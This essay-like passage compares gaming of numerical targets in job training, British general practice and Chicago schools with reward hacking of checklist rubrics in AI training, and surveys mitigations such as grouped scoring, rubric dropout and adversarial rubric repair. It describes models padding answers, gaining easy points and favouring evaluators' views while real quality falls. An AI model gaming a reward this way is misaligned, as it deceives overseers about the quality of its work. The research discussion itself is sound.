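Governments paid training centres, doctors and schools according to numerical targets long before language models were trained on checklists. The goals behind those targets were often vague or disputed. Researchers have compared what the targets counted with what they left out. In three well-studied cases, the people being scored responded to the targets, but the rest of their work did not always suffer.

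### Job training in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 set up a federal training programme for people on low incomes. More than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidised jobs at private firms and help with job searches. The Act required them to serve people "who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. The people who can benefit may not be the ones most in need, so the law contained much the same conflict that the invented ministry faced when choosing whether to prioritise average earnings or the poorest entrants.

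The government scored centres on simpler measures, mainly how many trainees were in work and what they earned, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. A successful centre could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget, but it couldn't pay this to staff as bonuses.

The programme was meant to raise trainees' earnings, but these scores measured the earnings themselves, so a centre got full credit for a trainee who would have found the same job without help. Training can also lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

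Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, checked whether the scores tracked the gains anyway. They used an experiment at 16 centres, where a lottery decided which accepted applicants could enter the programme and which had to stay out for 18 months. They sorted the men and women into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race and education. For each group, they estimated how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, then checked whether the groups with the best scores had gained the most.

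In 20 of 32 comparisons (four official measures by four kinds of gain, for men and women separately), the groups with better scores had smaller gains. Among women, for example, each extra dollar of hourly pay on leaving the programme was associated with a 30-month earnings gain about $1,700 smaller. The measures predicted gains best among men, where groups with more people in work after 13 weeks tended to gain more. No measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains.

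Heckman and colleagues' description of these relationships as "essentially a zero correlation" fits the results better than their description of some as perverse. Only one of the 32 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Even this description may slightly understate how informative the targets are, because the estimated gains were imprecise (only 1,147 people had usable earnings data for 30 months), and random error in the gains makes any measure look less informative.

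The experiment shows that the proxy was poor, but not that scoring made the training worse, because every centre in it had targets. Critics mainly feared *cream skimming*, which means choosing applicants who will score well whether or not the programme helps them. Heckman and colleagues estimate that this did little to reduce the total gains, because most kinds of applicant gained similar amounts. They add that any objection to cream skimming has to be about fairness.

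Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite and favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. In data from four centres, accepted applicants were less likely to enrol if they were black, poor or had not finished high school. That looks like cream skimming, though some of these applicants may have decided not to enrol.

A later Dutch reform, which raised the share of contractors' pay that depended on results to 100%, is a more direct test of stronger incentives. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that it seemed to increase job placements among people who were easier to employ, but the quality of those placements, judged by how long the jobs lasted, stayed about the same.

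### General practice in Britain

In April 2004, the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework began linking as much as 25% of family doctors' income to 146 indicators. There were so many partly because the designers wanted to stop doctors from focusing on too few things. Seventy-six were clinical, such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. The others covered the organisation of care and patients' experience.

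Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They followed 23 activities that earned money under the scheme and 19 that did not. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years before practices learned the details of the targets and compared it with what the practices later recorded.

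In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose significantly above their projections. Some of the largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked. Practices recorded this for 35% of their stroke patients in 2002–3 and 86% in 2004–5. The unpaid activities stayed close to their projections at first, but by the third year the unpaid measurement activities, such as blood tests, were on average 5.6% below theirs, and the unpaid prescribing activities had also fallen below theirs.

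Care that earned no money still improved, but more slowly than expected. Practices had cholesterol records for 31% of patients with peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) in 2002–3 and for 54% in 2006–7, compared with the 64% expected from the earlier trend. One exception was osteoarthritis, where more patients had their weight or body mass index on record than projected, perhaps because practices were weighing more patients in general.

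It is uncertain how much of the shortfall comes from diverted effort. The scheme started everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no comparison group and had to assume that the old trends would have continued. Some trends couldn't have continued for long, since they were approaching 100%. Six of the paid activities also fell significantly below their projections by the third year, which a shift towards paid work doesn't easily explain. Doctors may have reached a practical limit, or relaxed once they had done enough to earn the maximum payment. But the unpaid activities did worse than the paid ones relative to their trends, which is some evidence that doctors gave them less attention.

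The two groups also differed in that six of the ten unpaid prescribing activities were things doctors should avoid, such as giving antibiotics for most coughs, while the scheme mainly rewarded doctors for doing recommended things. Doran and colleagues suggest that this emphasis may have drawn attention away from patient safety. The medical checklists used to train AI models had the same imbalance.

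Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. They report the median difference from earlier trends, in percentage points:

| Activities | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

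The figures for activities that never earned payment come from Doran and colleagues' study, so they don't confirm it independently. The figures for when payment stopped are easier to interpret than those for when it began, because recorded quality had been stable beforehand. One of the withdrawal studies, by Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), also compared Scotland, which dropped the scheme in 2016, with England, which kept it.

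Most of these figures measure what practices recorded. Doctors may have given the same care throughout but recorded it only while they were paid to. Evidence on patients' health is mixed. Ho and colleagues report that hospital admissions for conditions covered by the scheme fell compared with other admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the targeted conditions didn't fall faster than expected from other countries' experience. In surveys, patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, which suggests that this valuable but unpaid part of general practice declined a little.

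### School tests in Chicago

In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score in reading and maths on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a year. Schools where too few pupils met national norms on the test went on probation. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that 71 elementary schools were on probation in the first year, and that their teachers were extremely worried about their jobs.

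Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, used individual pupils' records to compare Chicago's scores with the city's earlier trends and with changes in other large Midwestern cities. Reading and maths scores on the Iowa test rose sharply under the accountability policy. But the policy didn't raise younger pupils' scores on Illinois's own test, which had much lower stakes. If these pupils had become much better at reading and maths in general, their scores on both tests should have improved.

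Jacob compared answers to individual questions and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder. Greater effort could explain some of the gap between the two tests, since a child has less reason to concentrate on a test that doesn't count. It is therefore unclear how much the pupils had learned. The younger ones seem to have learned no more, as measured by the state test, than they would have anyway, but not clearly less.

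Teachers also shifted attention away from science and social studies, which had lower stakes. This shift matches the multitask model's prediction more closely than the gap between the tests does.

How a target counts success also affects who gets attention. Many school systems count how many pupils reach a set standard, so a school gains more by helping a pupil just below it than one far below or already above. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied the Chicago reforms of 1996 and the federal law No Child Left Behind, which brought similar incentives in 2002. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the ability range, but the lowest-achieving pupils didn't do better. A school's pass rate can therefore improve without any benefit to the pupils furthest behind.

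The same pattern appeared outside Chicago. Jacob's later study, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared states' own tests with a national assessment that had few consequences. In several states, scores rose considerably more on the state tests than on the national one.

### Diverted effort and altered records

In these examples, the scores were mostly true. Chicago pupils did get more answers right, even if they learned less than the scores suggested. But a score can also rise because someone changes what goes into the record.

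Suppose 100 people finish a training course and 58 of them have jobs, but the target is 60%. If the training centre waits until next year to report ten of the jobless trainees, it can report that 58 out of 90, or 64%, are in work, which meets the target even though no more trainees have found jobs.

JTPA centres could choose, within limits, when to record that a trainee had left, which gave them some freedom to report results strategically. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke asked whether this was just an accounting trick or also took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal, so altering the record can also divert effort.

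Falsifying records is a more serious form of gaming. In "Rotten Apples" (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt looked for cheating by Chicago teachers by searching for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by staff occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. At that rate, even if cheating added a full year's progress to every affected class, it would raise the city's average by only about a twentieth of a year. Cheating therefore probably explains only a small part of a large citywide rise, unless far more of it went undetected.

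Other cases fall in between. Chicago schools placed more pupils in special education and held more back before they reached the grades where promotion depended on the test. Some of those children may have needed the help or the extra year, but these decisions could also change whose scores counted. In British general practice, blood pressure readings that counted towards payment tended to be lower than readings at other times of the year, and were often exactly at the target. Ho and colleagues give this as an example of gaming, but you can't tell from one reading whether a doctor rounded the number down or repeated the measurement until it was low enough.

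An auditor can catch a false test score or a late report by comparing it with other records. Diverted effort is harder to catch without held-out criteria, because every number in the record may be correct.

Courty and Marschke suggest another way to detect gaming in *A General Test of Gaming*. They compare how closely a performance measure tracks an organisation's real goal before and after the organisation starts to reward performance on that measure. If the correlation falls, gaming is the likely reason. They found such a fall in data from a public-sector organisation. The test requires an independent measure of the goal, which is often missing. Heckman and colleagues had one for job training only because of an expensive experiment.

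### Adding a supervisor's judgment

Many employers try to correct these problems by asking a supervisor to judge the whole job. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, for example, paid factory workers by the piece but also gave them a yearly bonus that depended partly on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A worker who made parts quickly but never helped anyone else could lose much of the bonus.

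George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed such arrangements in "Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts" (1994). They start from the problem that a court can't check a supervisor's opinion, so the firm could keep the bonus and claim the worker had done badly. The worker will therefore trust the promise only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by paying.

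In a simplified form of their model, let V be the firm's yearly profit while workers trust it, and F its yearly profit if they stop trusting it and it has to rely on a formula alone. If b is the bonus and r is the interest rate, the firm keeps its promise when

b ≤ (V − F) ÷ r.

Suppose trust is worth £1,000 a year to the firm for each worker, and the interest rate is 10%. Workers can then believe a promised bonus of up to £10,000. If a better formula cuts the value of trust to £300 a year, the largest credible bonus falls to £3,000. Better objective measures can therefore weaken subjective rewards, and in the model they can make such rewards impossible even where they would have worked perfectly by themselves. In other cases the two support each other, because a formula can make a working relationship more profitable and so give the firm more reason to preserve it.

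Discretion also lets supervisors reward people they like, which Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel studied in "Favoritism in Organizations" (1996). Favouritism can make pay unfair, and because firms also use ratings to decide whom to promote, it can put people in the wrong jobs. A firm can limit the damage by giving supervisors less power over pay or by adopting fixed rules, but fixed rules bring back the problem that supervisors' judgment was meant to solve.

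Employees may also spend time influencing whoever evaluates them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called this *influence activity* in a 1988 paper, and pointed out that an organisation may do better to limit managers' discretion than to let everyone lobby them. Flattery can also keep supervisors from getting information they need. In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), Prendergast shows that workers who are rewarded when their reports match their manager's view have a reason to report what they think the manager believes, even if they privately know better.

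Finally, supervisors and workers may disagree about how well the work went, even if both are honest. W. Bentley MacLeod modelled such disputes in "Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation" (2003). Workers who think they did well but get a poor rating may retaliate, for example by working less. The best contract in his model avoids these conflicts by making pay vary less with performance than it would if everyone could observe performance directly. This may help explain why supervisors often give nearly everyone a similar rating.

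In 2016–17 and 2017–18, general practices in Tower Hamlets, east London, could leave the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national list of targets, without losing money. They could instead join a local payment scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices did so, and that performance on the framework's measures fell by a small but statistically significant amount. We would expect some drop if the doctors turned to other work, but the measures don't show whether that work was better for patients.

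### From people to trained models

The same broad pattern appears among doctors and teachers, which makes it more plausible that AI training will favour what a checklist names. But the evidence from institutions doesn't show how large the shift will be. Teachers and doctors had their own aims, and the Corpus Christi caseworkers helped the neediest applicants even though the targets gave them a reason not to. A model may also have useful habits from earlier training, but further training can change those habits directly, whereas a bonus only gives a caseworker a reason to act differently.

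The payments to British doctors were also capped. Once a practice reached the top threshold on an indicator, it earned nothing more for treating additional patients according to that indicator. Some rewards in AI training also have a maximum, but if the model is still far from reaching it, training keeps pushing in the same direction. This may partly explain why unrewarded quality fell much more in the medical AI experiments than in general practice, although the two sets of measures aren't directly comparable.

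Institutions and trained models also differ in what happens after the reward stops. Recorded care fell quickly when British practices stopped being paid for it, and *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that some checks on patients with serious mental illness changed as soon as payment ended, and changed again when it returned. A trained model generally keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it, so removing a bad checklist from the training process won't by itself undo habits the model has already picked up.

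Only some of the problems with subjective evaluation apply to training AI models. A developer doesn't have to persuade a model that a promised bonus will be paid, so Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's condition doesn't apply. But the "yes men" problem has a close counterpart. Although a model has no career to protect, training that rewards answers evaluators like may favour answers that agree with them.

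AI developers have one advantage over the people who studied these institutions: they can train copies of the same model with and without a given checklist, whereas nobody could rerun British general practice from 2004 without the payments. Developers can also apply Courty and Marschke's test by comparing checklist scores with experts' own ratings before and after training.

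## Can a better or constantly revised checklist close the gap?

If training on a checklist makes answers worse, developers can try to write a better one. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests this for the parts of AI alignment research where nobody can yet measure progress. He thinks researchers could probably write a careful checklist, optimise against it and keep refining it until it was so hard to hack that automated researchers "produce something interesting".

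That is a modest aim, and Leike offers it as a fallback for areas without a better measure. He prefers measures such as automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another into tempting situations and a separate judge model assesses how the tested model behaves. He also admits that his team at Anthropic hasn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite concentrating on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods didn't help much.

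In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that checklists will spread much further and that documents will come with a list of properties that several language models have checked, such as whether the facts are accurate and the central idea is new. AI judges could check a tax return against each tax rule, a legal memo for accurate citations, and an insurance decision for consistency with similar cases. He recommends asking a model for an answer and a way to verify it, much as programmers ask for a program and its tests.

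Such checks would be useful, but most cover only part of what the reader wants. A legal memo can cite every case accurately and still give bad advice. Cunningham also sketches how a sign of quality can lose its value. Suppose a reader can observe only

s = q + p,

where q is a document's quality and p is its polish. As long as the better writers also produce the more polished documents, s is a good guide to q. Once AI makes polish cheap, every document has a high p, and s tells the reader less about q. A checklist item has the same weakness if a writer can satisfy it cheaply without improving the document.

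### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which blames the fall in medical appropriateness mainly on adding up points, also tests another way of scoring. The usual reward is a weighted sum: the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. The alternative, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. Each group k has a weight Wₖ, the total weight of its criteria, and a single verdict gₖ. The verdict is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger the group's *failure clause*, which describes something that spoils the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is then

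R = Σ Wₖgₖ ÷ Σ Wₖ.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a checklist gives the reply 3 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 2 for asking the baby's age, and 1 for each of four pieces of advice on home care. The first two criteria form an urgency group, which fails if the emergency advice is hard to find. The other four form a home-care group.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped score |
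|---|---|---|
| Asks the age and covers home care, but never mentions emergency care | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Covers emergency care and the age, and nothing else | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Meets all six criteria, but puts the emergency advice at the end of a very long answer | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The weighted sum ranks the first answer above the second because the four easy points it gained outweigh the three it lost. Grouping reverses that order. The third answer meets every criterion on the list, and only the failure clause catches its fault.

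Grouping also reduces the reward for isolated easy points. If a group has three criteria and the model independently meets each of the other two half the time, meeting the third completes the group only a quarter of the time. The researchers found some of this effect before training any model. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points out of 100, but raised ProRubric's by only 2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test didn't lower the ordinary reward, but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8.

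The 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 for appropriateness after training with ProRubric, compared with 26.0 after training with the weighted sum. Its coverage score was also higher with ProRubric, at 35.0 compared with 32.1. But the model had scored 54.1 for appropriateness before training, so ProRubric recovered a little over a third of the points lost with the weighted sum. Judges who saw no checklist disagreed about whether the ProRubric model was better than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's answers in about two thirds of the medical pairs where it reached a verdict, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers 80% of the time.

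The researchers' explanation for the remaining loss is that the groups themselves still add up. A model can fail the urgency group and collect points for home care, and extra material still pays. The ProRubric model's answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, which left nothing to add up, appropriateness was 36.9, almost exactly the same. (That version may have had a different handicap. About two thirds of the time, all the model's answers to a question got the same reward, so it had less to learn from.)

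They also point out that the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out most of what the checklists required, so making answers fuller might require some loss of appropriateness. But the model that only imitated high-scoring answers improved on both measures, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Giving the essential criteria more weight didn't help. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, appropriateness was 25.3. Good weights are hard to find in any case. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers them from a person's choices between pairs of answers. This method can show that no weighted sum fits those choices. Even when one does, the weights need a separate check for wrong verdicts.

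Grouping doesn't seem to depend on strict scoring, since a version that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness. A version with no groups scored about the same, 36.7, when the judge read the original list and gave the whole answer one mark from 1 to 10. In these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. In science, where the criteria ask for things like a derivation, giving one mark for the whole list recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

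### Hiding part of the list

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the checklist unchanged but score each training step on a random selection of its criteria. The same selection applies to all the model's answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. The method targets generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. If half the training steps leave out that criterion, the summary doesn't raise the score on those steps.

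On average, leaving out criteria at random doesn't change which answers earn more reward. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the average answer, one because of a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 2 points on average. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a steadier signal in favour of the answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

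They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific checklists. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini, which also gave the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, marked the models on separate test questions. In the largest science run, the average score Claude gave late in training was 57.4 when they hid about half the criteria during training and 50.4 when they hid none. In medicine, the figures were 30.1 and 28.2.

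All the runs with the largest model reached about the same peak, and dropout mainly reduced the decline afterwards. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with about 30% of the criteria hidden and 16.4 with about 50% hidden. Hiding more criteria didn't always help, and at 60% the medical score was slightly lower than without dropout. There was only one run per condition, but the advantage appeared in both subjects and persisted when the researchers trained the largest model for longer.

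Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

The random selection can't include a requirement that was never on the list. Claude also marked the answers against written criteria, so its scores can't show harm that those criteria miss. This matters in medicine, where answers can score better on detailed criteria while becoming less appropriate.

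### Attacking the list before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before a model has a chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team, have AI models attack a checklist and repair it in rounds. The procedure works as follows:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that should still satisfy the checklist. For a question about the capital of France, it might correctly name Paris and then place it in Asia.
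2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the fault is there and is serious.
3. A repairer revises the checklist so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the fault without damaging the other criteria.

This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

To test the finished lists, the team used nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Checklists that a model wrote directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. After the attacks and repairs, this accuracy rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing actual answers and trying to make them bad. When it only described possible faults, accuracy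 was 71.7%. When it wrote answers that satisfied the list but didn't try to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

The team then trained three models on checklists from this method and several others, and compared the results on five measures. The repaired lists gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. One measure came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to general requests with another system's. After an adjustment for the judge's bias toward long answers, a 3-billion-parameter model won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on directly written lists and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones.

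This is better evidence than a higher checklist score, because the judge compared whole answers. But ordinary checklists already tend to help with general requests, as they did with writing and dialogue in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the test doesn't show that the attacks would prevent the loss in medical advice.

### Adding criteria during training

A model may exploit a loophole that no attacker thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, looks for differences that the list doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into new criteria. For example, a list might give full marks to any answer saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. If one answer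 adds irrelevant chemistry, the comparison can lead to a criterion that favours the more focused answer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval, among other benchmarks:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed lists written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same lists plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
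| The same lists plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The fixed lists seem to have raised the win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removes the whole gain. The lists with new criteria kept an improvement of two or three points. They also did better than lists that added the same general requirements to every question, though the adjustment removes most of that advantage too. The lists with general requirements won 44.4% before the adjustment and 30.3% after it.

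Rezaei and colleagues explain why adding criteria should help. They assume that the true standard is a weighted list, part of which is on the checklist and part of which is missing. Let g be the change that one step of training makes to the model, and g* the change it would make if the reward followed the true standard. Then

‖g* − g‖ ≤ c × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where c depends on the model. Finding missing criteria lowers the limit on how far wrong each step can go. Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as a move in this direction, and don't claim that it recovers the whole standard. The argument also needs the new criteria to be genuine parts of that standard. For a contested standard, the two officials at the invented ministry would have different lists of what was missing.

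In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revise checklists for a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. The language model that writes the criteria is given the research model's answers and the documents it found, so it can include facts it couldn't have supplied on its own. It also writes negative criteria to penalise any tricks it detects, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

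Revising the checklist accounts for only a small part of the finished model's large lead over earlier open models. Training without the new criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points out of 100, though the difference grew as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the finished model's average by almost 12 points. The benchmarks also used checklists written or approved by people, so they may omit the same things as the training checklists.

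### Does revision ever finish?

*Rubric Armor* argues that its lists converge. Accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. The lists hardly grew, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one set of questions, and most repairs seem to have made existing criteria more precise. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that every repair makes the list longer.

But accuracy levelled off with nearly a quarter of the comparisons still wrong. The same language model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. When its attacks stop succeeding, the list may be sound, but the attacker may also be unable to produce new kinds of attack, or the judge may not recognise the remaining faults. The team acknowledges that the judge's errors can carry over into the list. Using a different, more capable model to attack the finished lists would be a harder test.

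A checklist can probably never be complete. As with the medical checklists, the city can list most of what a library memo should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. A general criterion such as "contains nothing misleading" would cover faults nobody has thought of, but the judge would have to find them without help from the list, so that part of the standard would still be unwritten.

Revising a list after optimisation, as Leike proposes, has an advantage over reviewing it beforehand, because optimisation makes the loopholes it exploits easier to spot. Suppose a model invents a bus route in one memo out of 10,000. Someone who reads 100 memos has about a 1% chance of seeing an invented route. If inventing routes earns points, training may make it happen in half the memos, and the reader will almost certainly see one. Rare faults that earn no points stay rare, which is fine for library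 memos but not if a single fault could be catastrophic.

Reading outputs can also change what the reader wants. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps people write criteria for judging a language model's outputs. They noticed a problem they call *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have fixed them in advance.

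When criteria drift because judges are working out a standard they already hold, like the employment adviser's, revising the checklist can bring it closer to that standard. But where judges are partly making the standard as they grade, as with the toy car in the park, different model outputs could lead them to a different standard. The checklist might then stop changing only because people had got used to what the model produces. One precaution would be to have some judges who have never seen the model's earlier outputs grade the new ones, and check whether their verdicts match those of the original judges.

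Revision also uses up held-out criteria. Suppose the librarians' private ratings show that the memos ignore wheelchair access. If the city adds wheelchair access to the training list, it can no longer use it as an independent test. The city needs new held-out criteria after each round, and these get harder to find as the obvious ones move onto the list.

### Failures that nobody looks for

Most of these methods depend on somebody noticing a fault. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, new criteria can come only from differences between two answers, and the language model is told not to add any from its own knowledge. If every version of the library model uses visitor counts that leave out children without a library card, comparing the versions won't reveal the omission.

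Shao and colleagues go further and remove any revised criterion on which all of the model's answers score the same. This makes sense for training, because such a criterion can't show which answer is better. But the rule removes requirements that every answer fails as well as those that every answer meets. If all the memos in a batch omitted children, the rule would remove a new criterion about children. Their method keeps its initial criteria throughout, so a criterion about children would survive if somebody had written it before training.

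A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* raises a similar worry about automated research. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. The commenter adds that the judgments are too scattered to check one by one. A model that writes the code for an experiment also chooses what to plot and which patterns to examine, so a reviewer may never see what a different plot would have shown.

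Leike expects people to be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at human level, since alignment research is their own field. That should help them catch bad arguments in the work, but it helps less with noticing what the model left out. Cunningham's proposed checklist has separate columns for Claude, Gemini and GPT, which would catch errors that only one of them makes but not errors they share. People with different experience might catch those, which is a reason to show the memos to parents whose children use the library as well as to more language models.

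### Outcomes that take years to appear

Some faults show up only in the results. It may take three years to find out whether closing a branch library leads older residents to stop reading. A checklist can be revised hundreds of times during a few weeks of training, but those revisions have to rely on somebody's prediction of the result, and on that point the checklist will be no better than the prediction. Waiting for the actual result before each revision could limit the city to one revision every three years.

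Leike's other suggestions for research that is hard to judge include letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. These work when an experiment takes hours or days and does no harm if it fails, but not for a decision that can't be repeated many times, such as a city closing a library.

Cunningham makes a related distinction between properties that depend on human judgment, such as whether a joke is funny, and properties that depend on facts about the world, such as whether a treatment works. He expects AI to make reputation less important for the first kind, which are easy to verify, and more important for the second, which are hard to verify. Many of his own examples of checklist items are easy to verify because they concern the document itself. A judge can read an insurance claim and check whether it answers all the relevant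 questions, but no checklist can establish today that a new policy will have worked by 2030.

Early results can stand in for later ones if they predict them well. The American job-training programme's short-term measures mostly didn't predict later results, and it took a large experiment to find that out. The city could test its checklist more cheaply by scoring memos about branches it considered closing ten years ago and checking whether the high-scoring memos gave advice that turned out well. It would learn little about what would have happened had it made the opposite decisions. People also wrote those memos without seeing the checklist, so a checklist that identifies the good ones might still fail on memos from a model trained to score well on it.

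## Can an AI judge apply the standards nobody wrote down?

A librarian who has never seen the city's checklist could still object that a memo leaves out children or puts its recommendation on the last page. An AI judge might do the same if it read each memo as a whole and decided whether it was good. Such holistic judging doesn't require a complete checklist. But the judge has to know what competent people expect without being told, and keep applying that standard when its verdicts train the model that writes the memos.

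### Rules, standards and unfinished contracts

Lawmakers can spell out a requirement or leave it to judgment. In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared a rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. He argued that the main difference is when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone drives, whereas a court decides what "excessive" means after hearing about the road, the weather and the driver. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often, while a standard suits cases that are rare or varied.

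In these terms, a checklist is a set of rules, and "is this a good memo?" is a standard. Standards used to be expensive to apply because a skilled person had to judge every case. An AI judge can assess thousands of memos in an afternoon, so rules lose much of their cost advantage.

Courts also fill gaps in agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side meant the seller to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Law and culture supply the missing terms. *Law Informs Code* (2022) observes that standards such as "reasonable" and "material" often fill the gaps, and suggests building such standards into AI systems as reusable parts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because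 whoever settles a later dispute will know more than they do now.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't foresee every situation, and can't always turn what they care about into a score. They therefore propose research on AI systems that fill gaps in their instructions from shared norms, as people do. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including judgments, reviews and complaints, so the models have plausibly learned many norms that no checklist mentions. An AI judge is useful only if it also applies those norms when it scores an answer.

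### What judges notice without being told

AI judges without a checklist noticed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers, which judges with the checklist had scored as an improvement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more direct evidence. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed the weighted-sum reward, but it lowered the reward by 4.5 points out of 100 when the judge read the same checklist and gave the whole answer a single mark. No criterion forbade the test, so the judge apparently applied a standard that wasn't on the list. But that standard also had gaps, since deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by only 1.2 points.

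DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only modest. On a measure where random guessing scores about 0.5 at best, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. The largest gap was on criteria about how complex a response should be, where the judge scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57. The judge was also given written criteria, so the comparison can't show whether it would have produced them by itself.

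### Opposite verdicts on the same science answers

Two AI judges can each apply an unwritten standard and reach opposite conclusions. In the same researchers' blind comparisons of science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the checklist-trained model and GPT-5.6-luna the untrained one. The researchers counted a preference only if the judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. Over 300 pairs, the results were:

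| Judge | Preferred the untrained model | No stable preference | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
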